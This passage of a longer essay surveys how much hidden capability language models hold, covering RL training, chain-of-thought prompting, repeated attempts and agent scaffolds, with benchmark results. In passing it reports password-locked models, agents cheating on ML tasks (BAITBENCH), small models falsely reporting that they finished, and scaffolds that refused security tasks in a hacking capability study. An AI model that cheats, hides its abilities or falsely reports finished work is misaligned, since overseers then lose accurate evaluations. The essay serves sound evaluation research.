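Developers use large-scale reinforcement learning to improve models at math and programming, where a program can check the answers. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its old ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained this way with the "base" models they started from. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. When both had tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. On one math test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percent ahead after 128 attempts.

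Suppose a base model solves an easy problem in 50 percent of its attempts and a hard one in 2 percent, and training changes those rates to 95 percent and 0.1 percent. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 26 to about 48 percent, but its chance of solving the hard problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99 to 23 percent. The pattern in this invented example resembles one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, in which the average score for one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

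Training can make a model worse at hard problems because it rarely comes across a correct solution to them. That run drew eight attempts at each problem. If the model succeeds 2 percent of the time, all eight attempts fail about 85 percent of the time, so there is nothing to reward, while rewards for easier problems keep changing the weights. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise finds that problems a model solves only through repeated attempts are most at risk.

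A base model given enough attempts might reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved in a set of school-level math questions. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. Results were similar in programming, where a program must pass a series of tests, which is almost impossible by luck. This is good evidence that the base models could already solve most of these problems.

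Yue and colleagues also found, in a check of just two problems, that base models assigned fairly high probabilities to solutions written by the trained models, as one would expect if the training had only made existing solutions more common. Fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the model's results above the base model's at every number of attempts, so this training does seem to have taught something new.

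Several studies from 2026 found that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a model with 14 billion parameters gained 2.1 points on single attempts, while the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts fell from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports matching the accuracy of models trained by reinforcement learning on two math tests by changing less than 0.5 percent of a base model's parameters, using only 100 problems. These small figures may understate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the base model was copying the trained model's probabilities, which contain far more information than rewards do, and because even 0.27 percent of a billion-parameter model is 2.7 million parameters.

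However, a falling total does not prove that the model learned nothing new, because it can hide real gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost a larger number of problems it could previously solve, so its total fell. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports a similar exchange. The standard method lost 6.3 percent of the problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4 percent.

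The base model may still have had some of these abilities before the extra training. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77 percent of the time, and the problem will then look beyond the model's ability. To show that the ability is new, researchers would have to give the base model many thousands of attempts at each newly solved problem, or show that the trained model uses a method that never appears in the base model's solutions.

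The base model does not always solve more problems than the trained model when both get many attempts, either. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning on school math. Its success rate on the first attempt rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent, and the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent. They take this as proof that the base model already had the knowledge. That is a fair reading for the 94.5 percent of problems it could already solve, but the extra 2.4 points could be either new ability or rare successes becoming common.

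*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* takes a middle position. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so small improvements in the steps can greatly improve the whole. If a solution has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will succeed about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the figure to 95 percent, without teaching any new kind of step, the model will succeed about once in 13 attempts.

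This seems the best account of the dispute, because it explains how training on old skills can produce new results. Whether the long solution counts as "latent" depends partly on the definition. Under the test proposed earlier, the model already had the steps but became reliable only through thousands of rewards. The studies also don't show what much longer training would do. Yue and colleagues suggest that better exploration, or many rounds of interaction with an environment, might produce reasoning that the base model lacks.

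### Abilities that form before prompts reach them

*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) proposed that an ability can form during training before ordinary prompts can reach it. Researchers can test this idea by examining all of a model's checkpoints, the copies that developers save at intervals during training. Archaeologists can't test a similar idea about prehistoric people this way, because they have no living people from each millennium to study.

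Bangera and Gupta examined 13 checkpoints from reinforcement learning, but none from the main training run, where most abilities form. They planted mistakes in the reasoning for math problems and trained probes, which are simple programs that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, to detect the mistakes. If the model had been getting better at recognizing mistakes without showing it, the probes should have become more accurate. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored between about 0.80 and 0.84 throughout, with no clear change, so there was no sign of this ability growing unseen.

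Other work finds information inside finished models that does not appear in their answers. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models represent what a request requires, such as looking something up, doing a calculation or changing a record. Probes of four models classified between 92.5 and 94.8 percent of requests correctly before the models wrote anything. The same models did much worse when asked to classify the requests in words.

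The comparison favors the probes, which learned from 1,600 labeled requests while the models saw only four examples in their prompts. Some of the gap may come from the probes learning the researchers' categories better. But Choo and colleagues also trained ordinary text classifiers on the same 1,600 requests and tested them on misleading ones, such as a question about a report called "Current Stock" that already states the number asked for. The probes beat the best of these classifiers by about 20 to 24 points, so the models' internal activity contains information that is hard to get from the wording alone. This doesn't show that the models can use that information when they act.

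To show that an ability existed before the model displayed it, researchers would need a checkpoint that fails with ordinary prompts but succeeds with a different prompt or a small adjustment to its internal activity. The new prompt or adjustment would also have to work without supplying the skill. Fine-tuning each checkpoint would be less convincing, because an early checkpoint might quickly learn the skill from the fine-tuning.

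### Ability already present or quickly learned

The number of training examples is a poor guide to whether training revealed an ability or taught it. The locked models needed a few hundred examples before they answered multiple-choice questions well, even though they could already do so when given the password. The navigator, however, can learn something new from a single number.

Success without any change to the weights is much better evidence that a model already had an ability than success after training. A password that restores an ability proves it was there, and a base model that occasionally writes a program that passes every test can already write that program. The 13-parameter result is nearly as strong, because 208 bits are too few to teach a general skill in math, although they could supply one missing fact or bring out memorized problems. When a model improves by copying a stronger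 one, or solves a problem only after reinforcement learning, it is safer to assume that it has learned something, unless the base model also succeeds given enough attempts.

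## Gains from prompting and repeated attempts

The best-known way to improve a model's results without changing its weights is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

### The discovery of step-by-step prompting

OpenAI's GPT-3, described in a mid-2020 paper, was poor at arithmetic. According to the writer Gwern, early users found a way around this in July 2020, some of them while playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. The model failed most simple multiplication problems, but users could get it to solve them by writing a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step. One early user, in the discussion of the forum post *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, writes that finding the right prompts "was not trivial" and that they almost quit several times. Enthusiasts discussed the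 trick widely, and several academic groups later rediscovered it.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured the effect of writing out the reasoning in each example of a "few-shot" prompt. Researchers already used few-shot prompts, which contain a few example questions with their answers. The table gives scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level math problems, for Google's PaLM models and OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Prompts with and without the reasoning both contained eight examples.

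| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3 family | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 family | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step." The score of text-davinci-002, a later member of the GPT-3 family, rose from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K and from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, an easier set of problems. A model can learn a little about how to solve such problems from eight worked examples, but these five words contain no arithmetic, so the model must already have had the skill. The wording still mattered, since "Let's think" gave 57.5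 percent on MultiArith and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5 percent, slightly worse than no phrase.

Some of the apparent gains came from how the researchers asked for the final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the step-by-step phrase seemed to raise the score from 12.7 to 54.8 percent. But when the researchers worded the request for the final answer slightly differently, the model scored 54.3 percent without the phrase and 52.3 percent with it. The gain on MultiArith remained after the same change, with scores of 22.7 percent without the phrase and 79.3 percent with it.

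The famous figures also overstate what the original GPT-3 could do, because they come from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions using data from as late as June 2021. When Kojima and colleagues tested the original 175-billion-parameter model on MultiArith, the phrase raised its score only from 3.3 to 19.0 percent. The model scored 44.3 percent when given worked examples with reasoning, compared with 8.1 percent when the examples had only answers. The 2020 model therefore had a large hidden ability, but later training made it much larger or much easier to reach.

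Results also depended on who wrote the prompt. Wei and colleagues tried to get models to reverse a list of five items. Two of them could not write a prompt that worked despite their best attempts, but a third wrote one that got the models to do the task perfectly. Without that prompt, the other two might reasonably have concluded that the models lacked the ability.

### Why writing out the steps helps

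A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token. If it has to answer immediately, it must solve the whole problem in the calculation for the first few tokens. If it first writes that two cans of three tennis balls make six balls, the six is in its context, and the next step only has to add it to the starting number of balls. The written steps work like the pencil and paper in the earlier multiplication example.

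Wei and colleagues tested other explanations using LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, which scored 6.5 percent on GSM8K with ordinary examples and 14.3 percent with examples that included reasoning. To test whether the model only needed more tokens in which to calculate, they had it write a row of dots before answering, and it scored 6.4 percent. To test whether the reasoning only helped it recall relevant knowledge, they put the reasoning after the answer, and it scored 6.1 percent. Writing just an equation gave 5.4 percent. Of these variations, only writing the steps in words before the answer raised the score. The researchers also read 50 correct answers and found that at most two came from faulty reasoning.

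Large models gained more because they made fewer mistakes in the steps. One problem asks how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the largest PaLM converted the feet to 48 inches and answered 8. Wei and colleagues sorted 45 of the smaller model's errors; 20 were misunderstandings of this kind and 18 left out a step. The largest model fixed a substantial share of both. As in the earlier example of a 50-step solution, small improvements in each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing correctly.

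Asking the smallest models to reason made them slightly worse, because they wrote fluent but illogical steps and some never reached a usable answer. Someone who tested the method only on small models would have had no reason to expect the jump in larger ones.

### After developers trained the habit in

Developers soon began fine-tuning models to write out their reasoning without being prompted to. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) describes "reasoning models" that reserve part of their context for this, some of which adjust the amount of reasoning to the question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning has also made chain of thought work in smaller models, and that developers can train a small model to reason this way on a larger model's reasoning. A standard test of such a model already includes most of the benefit, so its score has risen and this part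 of the overhang has shrunk.

Reasoning prompts still help some models and tasks more than others. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a review by Sprague and others that found significant gains mainly in math and symbolic tasks. On other tasks, such as questions of knowledge or common sense, the prompts did little or lowered scores. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues' reasoning prompt had already lowered text-davinci-002's score on a common-sense test from 68.8 to 64.6 percent.

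*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) found that a reasoning prompt could greatly raise or lower scores on a test of spatial reasoning. At one level of the test, the prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2 to 42.7 percent but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points. The DeepSeek result shows that a simple change of prompt can still quadruple a recent model's score on some tasks. At another level, most of the models with public weights lost between 14 and 27 points. Much of that loss occurred because the test required answers in a strict data format and limited their length, and the written reasoning used up the space. The share of valid answers from Mistral-7B fell from 70.4 to 7.3 percent, which shows how a poor test setup can hide an ability.

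People can also adjust how much a reasoning model writes. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* found that results were more consistent when the prompt told the model to "think hard" than when the model set the amount of reasoning itself. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) instead used a prompt that made reasoning models skip their long reasoning. As the number of attempts grew, their chance of solving a problem at least once matched or exceeded their chance with long reasoning, and they used far fewer tokens. For the same number of tokens, many short attempts usually beat fewer long ones. Yue and colleagues' base models had also caught up with trained ones when given more attempts.

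### Many attempts at the same task

The usual measure of repeated attempts is pass@k, which *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) traces to HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems. The formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, assumes that attempts are independent and that each succeeds with probability *p*.

If a model succeeds on 1 percent of attempts, the chance that it fails 250 times in a row is 0.99^250, or about 8 percent, so it has about a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who saw only one attempt would almost certainly conclude that the model could not do the task. Even a tester who made 100 attempts would have a 37 percent chance of seeing no success.

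The formula is easy to misuse because *p* must be the success rate on a particular problem, and people usually know only a model's average over many. Suppose two models both average 1 percent on a benchmark of 100 problems. The first has a 1 percent chance on every problem, while the second always solves one problem and never solves the other 99. After 250 attempts at each problem, the first will have solved about 92 of them and the second still only one. The simple calculation assumes that attempts at a benchmark are independent, but a failure on a problem is a sign that the problem is hard for that model and that the next attempt will probably fail too.

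Models also often produce the same text twice, so each further sample tends to add less that is new (*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, 2026). *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested a way to make attempts differ more. On 61 GSM8K problems that a model had never solved with ordinary sampling, the method raised the average success rate per attempt by 11.3 percentage points, and the model solved about 54 percent of the problems at least once. For ten attempts, the number used in the paper's worked figures, the formula predicts about 70 percent. One would expect this shortfall if some problems became much easier while the model still could not solve others.

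*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) measured how the pass rate on HumanEval grows with the number of attempts. If *Q* is the share of problems solved within *k* attempts, the results for any one model roughly follow

−ln *Q* = *a* × *k*^(−*b*)

where *a* depends on how well the model does with one attempt and *b* on how quickly further attempts help. For an invented model that solves 20 percent of problems at the first attempt and has *b* = 0.5, the formula gives 60 percent after 10 attempts and 85 percent after 100. If every problem had the same 20 percent success rate, the model would reach 89 percent after 10 attempts and practically 100 percent after 100. The measured kind of curve rises more slowly because the problems still unsolved are the hard ones.

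*b* was higher for models trained with more computing power, so these models started from a higher score and also gained more from extra attempts. If this holds for other tasks, a single-attempt test will understate the advantage of the most capable models. But the curve comes from short programming problems and may look different for tasks that take a person days.

### Recognizing the right answer

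A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. With programming problems, software can run each program and check the result. Hacking is often similar, since a successful break-in proves that the program works, although failed attempts on a real target might alert its owner. Each recipe for a chemical may need a laboratory test, in which case checking 250 attempts would take a lot of work.

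When nobody can check a model's answers, one option is to have it answer each question many times and take the most common answer. Kojima and colleagues did this with the largest PaLM model, using 40 answers per GSM8K question, and its score rose from 43.0 to 70.1 percent. This kind of voting needs no outside knowledge, but it fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one, which will normally be the case if the model gets the right answer only 1 percent of the time.

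Another option is to train a second model to score the attempts. This can find a rare correct answer, but *Best-of-Majority* (2025) stresses that the scoring model must be accurate. With a bad scorer, extra attempts can make the final result worse, because each new wrong answer is another one it might score too highly. As with the calculator, part of the skill in the final result comes from the scorer.

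### Comparing gains with training compute

Ten extra points on a math test and ten extra points on a translation test may represent very different amounts of progress. To compare such gains, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, asked how much more computing power developers would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with the help of a new prompt, and a model without the prompt would need training compute *C*′ to match it, then

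compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

Developers rarely train the exact model needed for this comparison, so Davidson and colleagues usually looked for a small model with the enhancement that beat a larger one without it. In the GSM8K table above, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored 29.9 percent with chain-of-thought prompting, while the 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored 17.9 percent without it. Both trained on the same amount of text, so the larger model took about 540/62, or nearly nine, times as much training compute. On this benchmark, chain-of-thought prompting therefore improved the smaller model's score by at least as much as a roughly ninefold increase in training compute.

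Most of the enhancements in the survey were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. The survey also included tools and scaffolds, but the table covers only prompting and repeated attempts.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | more than 26 on one language benchmark, about 2 on two others | none | 5 to 50 times higher |
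| Chain of thought | about 9 on several benchmarks | none | up to 10 times higher |
| Scoring model that picks the best of 100 attempts | more than 26 on math problems | about 0.05% of original training | about 200 times higher |
| A million attempts at each programming problem instead of 1,000 | about 100 | none | about 1,000 times higher |

Enhancements that needed fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent as much compute as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, so 1 percent would be $500,000 and 0.01 percent would be $5,000. Many more people can afford these sums than the price of training a leading model. Repeated attempts are expensive for a company that answers millions of questions a day, but not for someone who needs one success.

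These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on other researchers' results, which may come from benchmarks chosen to make a new method look good. They also note that PaLM's developers trained the largest version on too little text for its size. With enough text, it would have scored higher without reasoning prompts, so the gain from those prompts would have looked smaller.

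A second estimate for chain of thought used data from models that had probably had better training. On seven of eight benchmarks, the gain was only a factor of 1.2 to 2. On the eighth, the gain could not be calculated because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. Most of these tests involved less math than the earlier ones, so the two estimates do not contradict each other. But a ninefold gain is clearly not typical of all tasks.

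An enhancement can also match a large increase in compute because extra training does little for the task, rather than because the enhancement does a lot. On a test of joining the last letters of two names, chain of thought helped more than a 67-fold increase in compute. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM scored only about 18 percent with chain of thought, but the 540-billion-parameter version scored just 7.6 percent without it.

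One also cannot multiply the gains from separate enhancements. A vote and a scoring model both choose among attempts, so using one leaves less for the other to add. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns but had too little data to measure them. Their most extreme estimate was a gain of 1,200,000 on one math benchmark, from combining fine-tuning on scientific papers with voting. They consider some of these figures implausible, and they seem right. The survey is good evidence that improvements that take little compute can matter as much as much larger training runs on some tasks, but it gives no reliable factor for adjusting a model's safety test.

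### How long the gains went unnoticed

Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the paper by Wei and colleagues on chain-of-thought prompting. He takes this as a sign that it may not be possible to evaluate a model's capabilities reliably before release. But the delay was mostly in measuring the method and spreading word of it. By Gwern's account, users had found it within about two months of the GPT-3 paper. With more time, or more people trying odd prompts, testers might well have found it before release.

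The plain phrase was easier to use, but results for it took longer to appear. Reynolds and McDonell suggested a similar phrase in 2021, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", but did not measure its effect across many tasks. Kojima and colleagues later found that it scored 72.2 percent on MultiArith, nearly as high as their own phrase. The published results for the plain phrase came about two years after the original GPT-3 appeared, and less than a year after the end of text-davinci-002's training data.

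Other gains involved little or no delay. The GPT-3 paper itself reported the benefit of putting solved examples in a prompt. Asking a model the same question many times was an obvious idea, and by 2021 researchers had defined pass@k and trained a model to score GPT-3's attempts. The main obstacles to repeated attempts were the cost of running the model and the lack of a good way to check its answers.

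On this evidence, people take between a few weeks and two years to discover a simple, general gain. The range is probably too short, because it includes only gains that somebody found. People also tend to stop experimenting with a model once a better one replaces it, so if GPT-3 had an ability that would have taken ten years to discover, probably nobody is looking for it now.

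## Gains from tools and scaffolds

A better prompt can change what a model writes, but a model that only writes text cannot open a file or run a program itself; a scaffold can do both for it.

### How a scaffold handles a software task

Suppose a calendar program crashes for anyone born on February 29, and someone asks a coding assistant to fix it. The scaffold starts the context with the bug report, some standing instructions and a list of actions the model may request, such as searching the code, reading or changing a file, or running the tests.

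The program may have thousands of files, far more text than the context can hold, so the model first requests a search for the word "birthday". The scaffold runs the search and returns the matching lines. The model then requests the most promising file, and the scaffold adds its contents to the context. The code in that file replaces the year in a person's date of birth with the current year. For someone born on February 29, this produces a date that doesn't exist in most years.

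The model writes a correction that moves the birthday to March 1. The scaffold applies it to a separate copy of the program, where mistakes do no damage, and runs the project's tests. One test fails because the correction also moved the birthday in leap years. With the error message in its context, the model writes a second correction, and all the tests pass.

On a longer task, old files and error messages would fill the context, so the scaffold might delete the oldest material or replace it with a summary. The model could then easily repeat a faulty correction unless it had a saved note such as "Moving every birthday to March 1 breaks leap years".

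Scaffolds also handle problems unrelated to the bug. If the tests freeze, the scaffold can stop and restart them. If the model keeps requesting the same action, some scaffolds interrupt it or restore an earlier copy of the code. A carefully designed scaffold runs the tests before accepting the model's report that it has finished. Most scaffolds also limit the time or the number of steps.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) groups this work into six jobs, each of which a designer can do well or badly: presenting information, managing the context, running the loop, offering actions, storing work, and checking results.

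### What a scaffold releases and what it adds

In the calendar example, the model could already identify the fault once the code was in its context. The scaffold let the model use that ability by supplying the right file, but it also added search, test results and notes. Other scaffolds add exact arithmetic or a database of facts. Designers also build in their own knowledge. For example, a scaffold might make the model reproduce every fault before changing any code. This is an experienced programmer's method, and the model benefits from it even if it would never have worked that way unprompted.

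One way to measure how much a scaffold contributes is to remove the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a test in which AI systems collect trade records from a simulated online service. The service sends the records in pages, sometimes fails, and mixes in duplicates and totals that don't belong. The original scaffold handled all of these problems itself. Kimi and Claude models both averaged 97.5 points out of 100, while a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

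The researchers then left these decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the true ones. Scores for eight models now ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models. The original scoring had contributed to the near-tie by giving invented records as many points as correct ones. But better scoring alone did not separate the models. Under the original scaffold they all submitted identical data, so the first scores reflected the scaffold's ability almost entirely.

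Even a very simple scaffold can release a lot of capability. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold for small models that run on an ordinary computer. Such models often stop and report success before producing the file the user asked for. The scaffold checks whether the file exists and meets simple requirements, and blocks the model from finishing if it doesn't. When Wang and Huang switched off five of the six completion checks, the average score on 18 tasks fell by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1. Putting the same instruction into the prompt did not make up the difference.

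A message that a file is missing contains almost no information about how to write the file, so the models must already have been able to do much of the task. The total advantage of the Mingbird scaffold is harder to interpret. A model with about 2 billion parameters scored 0.821 with Mingbird and 0.271 with the best of three other scaffolds, but the scaffolds differ in many ways, and Mingbird's developers chose the tasks.

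### The GAIA comparison

Researchers can measure how much a scaffold matters by running the same model in several scaffolds. Starace (2026) did this with five models and three scaffolds in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, after publicly recording the predictions and planned analysis. GAIA is a benchmark that tests general assistants on questions that may require searching the web, reading files and combining several facts. Starace used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, and ran each model three times on every question in each scaffold.

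The simplest scaffold was a loop in which the model alternated between reasoning and using a tool. In the second scaffold, the same model served as a planner, an actor that carried out the plan, and a rater that could reject the answer and send it back. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without using tools and then carried it out in a fresh context.

Starace predicted that the choice of scaffold would change at least one model's score by 10 points or more on the easier questions, and that it would matter less for the leading models. Starace also expected the three-role scaffold to beat the simple loop only on the harder questions, and planning first to help with questions that came with documents.

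The table gives the results for the harder questions, leaving out runs that ended because of a fault in Anthropic's service.

| Model | Simple loop | Three roles | Plan first | Best gain over simple loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 19 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 points |
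| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 points |

Opus gained the most, 28 points, but this figure depends on how one treats the interrupted runs. The fault ended 43 of Opus's 258 runs with the three-role scaffold and hardly affected the simple loop. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gain falls to 14 points. The true figure is probably in between. The interrupted runs would surely have produced some correct answers, but they had all run into trouble fetching a web page, and their questions may have been harder than average.

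The scaffolds also had different tools. The simple loop had a web browser that the model had to operate, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor. Starace had planned to give all three the same tools and acknowledges that comparisons with the simple loop mix the effects of the tools with those of the scaffold. Opus's scores with the three-role and plan-first scaffolds, which had identical tools, differ by only about one point, so most of its large gain could have come from better tools rather than a better way of organizing the work.

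For other models, the scaffold's organization clearly mattered. With the same tools, Haiku scored 26 points higher with a three-role scaffold than with a plan-first one, while Gemini scored 11 points lower. A tester who used only one of these scaffolds for both models would have underestimated one of them.

The results did not support the prediction that stronger models would be less affected by the choice of scaffold. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But Haiku's gap arose mainly because planning before answering halved its score, not because any scaffold helped it much. On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap.

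In the table, gains rise from Haiku to Opus and then fall for Gemini and GPT-5.5, which already did well with the simple loop. A weak model may not be able to use a good scaffold, while a model that already answers three-quarters of the questions has little room to improve. Five models are too few to establish this, and on a harder benchmark GPT-5.5 might have gained as much as Opus did here.

Haiku did poorly on the easier questions when it planned first, which was enough to confirm the predicted 10-point difference. On the harder questions, all three Claude models scored higher with the three-role scaffold than with the simple loop, but the scaffold's advantage for Gemini and GPT-5.5 was within the margin of error. Planning first gave no reliable advantage on questions with documents, though there were only 16 of these.

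Starace also ran every model with its built-in reasoning switched off, to save money. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan may partly replace that reasoning, so the gains could be smaller in normal use.

Good scaffolds take time to build, and testers cannot spend that time on every model. Starace notes that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two models in one study and tuned less for the rest.

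### Scaffolds for programming

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects, and a solution counts if it passes tests that the model has not seen. Guo and colleagues collected published results for the same models in different scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, solved between 33.6 and 53.6 percent of the problems, depending on the scaffold. Results for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, which are also several versions old, ranged from 73.2 to 77.6 percent.

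Both ranges may partly reflect differences between models rather than scaffolds. The lowest score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is dated June 2024, whereas other entries used a version from October 2024, so the model may have improved as well as the scaffold. Without that entry, the range narrows to 49.0 to 53.6 percent. The second range includes two models, because the 73.2 percent score is from Opus 4. Opus 4.5 alone solved 384 problems with a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 388 with a much more elaborate one. Reducing the amount of reasoning lowered the model's score with the simple scaffold by 2.4 points, three times the difference between the two scaffolds.

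Scaffolds still seem to matter for newer models. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, Guo and colleagues found that scores across scaffolds ranged from 58.0 to 76.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 59.4 to 80.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the 20 models with results from at least three scaffolds, the median gap between a model's highest and lowest scores was 13.6 points. These figures come from a public leaderboard, where teams may also have used different prompts or budgets, so some of the differences may not be due to the scaffold.

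Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, ran a more controlled comparison of scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified problems. They kept the computing environment and the 50-step limit the same. The minimal scaffold had no retries or context shortening. The improved one added both, along with simpler tool descriptions. The full one also checked the model's work at each step and could return to an earlier state when something went wrong. The scores are averages of two runs.

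| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Each model did better as the scaffold improved, by 8.5 to 13 points in total. The best and worst models in the same scaffold differed by only 2.5 to 5 points. The researchers take this as support for their view that scaffolds often matter more for long tasks than the choice among comparable leading models.

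That conclusion partly reflects the experiment's setup. The experiment used models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard, which kept the differences between models small, and a minimal scaffold that lacked features most products have. The gains from better scaffolds are convincing because all three models improved at both steps. The changes in ranking are less convincing because Kimi came first with the improved scaffold by only half a point, which is one extra success in 200 attempts.

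More tools do not always help. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a case in which the software company Vercel cut an AI system's tools from 15 to 2 and the system's success rate rose from 80 to 100 percent. A long list of tools takes up context and gives a model more chances to choose the wrong one.

### Small effects and unchanged totals

Some comparisons show no clear effect. In the GAIA study, none of the differences between GPT-5.5's scaffolds was larger than chance could explain. The gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds also overstates the effect of scaffolding, because luck alone will put it above zero even if the scaffolds are equally good. Wang and Huang tested Mingbird's features with tasks designed to trigger them one at a time. Two features changed how the model worked without a detectable change in its score, and another removed information it was supposed to preserve.

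*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI systems cheat on machine-learning tasks when a shortcut is available. Switching GPT-5.4 from its usual scaffold to another raised its cheating rate by 4.7 points, and the same switch lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 4.2 points, but both changes were within the margin of error. With only about 100 matched runs for each model, the experiment could have missed a real effect of several points. It also measured a tendency to cheat, which a scaffold might not change even if it greatly improved a model's ability.

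A scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without raising the total. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed about 30,000 runs on nine benchmarks. They could not tell whether overall performance varied more with the model or the scaffold, but they estimated an 84 percent probability that success on particular tasks varied more with the scaffold. This estimate is tentative because each benchmark had results from only two or three scaffolds.

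In a safety test, getting the same total score with different scaffolds can be misleading. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 hacking tasks in each of two scaffolds, but solves only 25 of the tasks in both. A tester would report 50 percent with either scaffold, but someone who used both could get the model to complete 75 of the tasks.

### When a scaffold fails because the model refuses

In late 2025, Jack Clark wrote about a "cyber capability overhang" in reference to ARTEMIS, a scaffold that directs several agents at once. Researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI built it to draw out models' abilities in computer security. They compared it with existing scaffolds and with human professionals at finding weaknesses in a real university network. Clark reports that ARTEMIS clearly outperformed the existing scaffolds, and concludes that today's AI systems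 are more powerful than they appear.

The result supports that conclusion, but some of the competing scaffolds failed for reasons that had little to do with ability. Two found nothing because they refused the task, and a third stalled early because its plan was too rigid. Their scores of zero make ARTEMIS's advantage look larger than its design alone can explain. A safety test could also go badly wrong if testers mistook a refusal for inability, since a different scaffold or wording might get the same model to attempt the task.

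### A new model in a new scaffold

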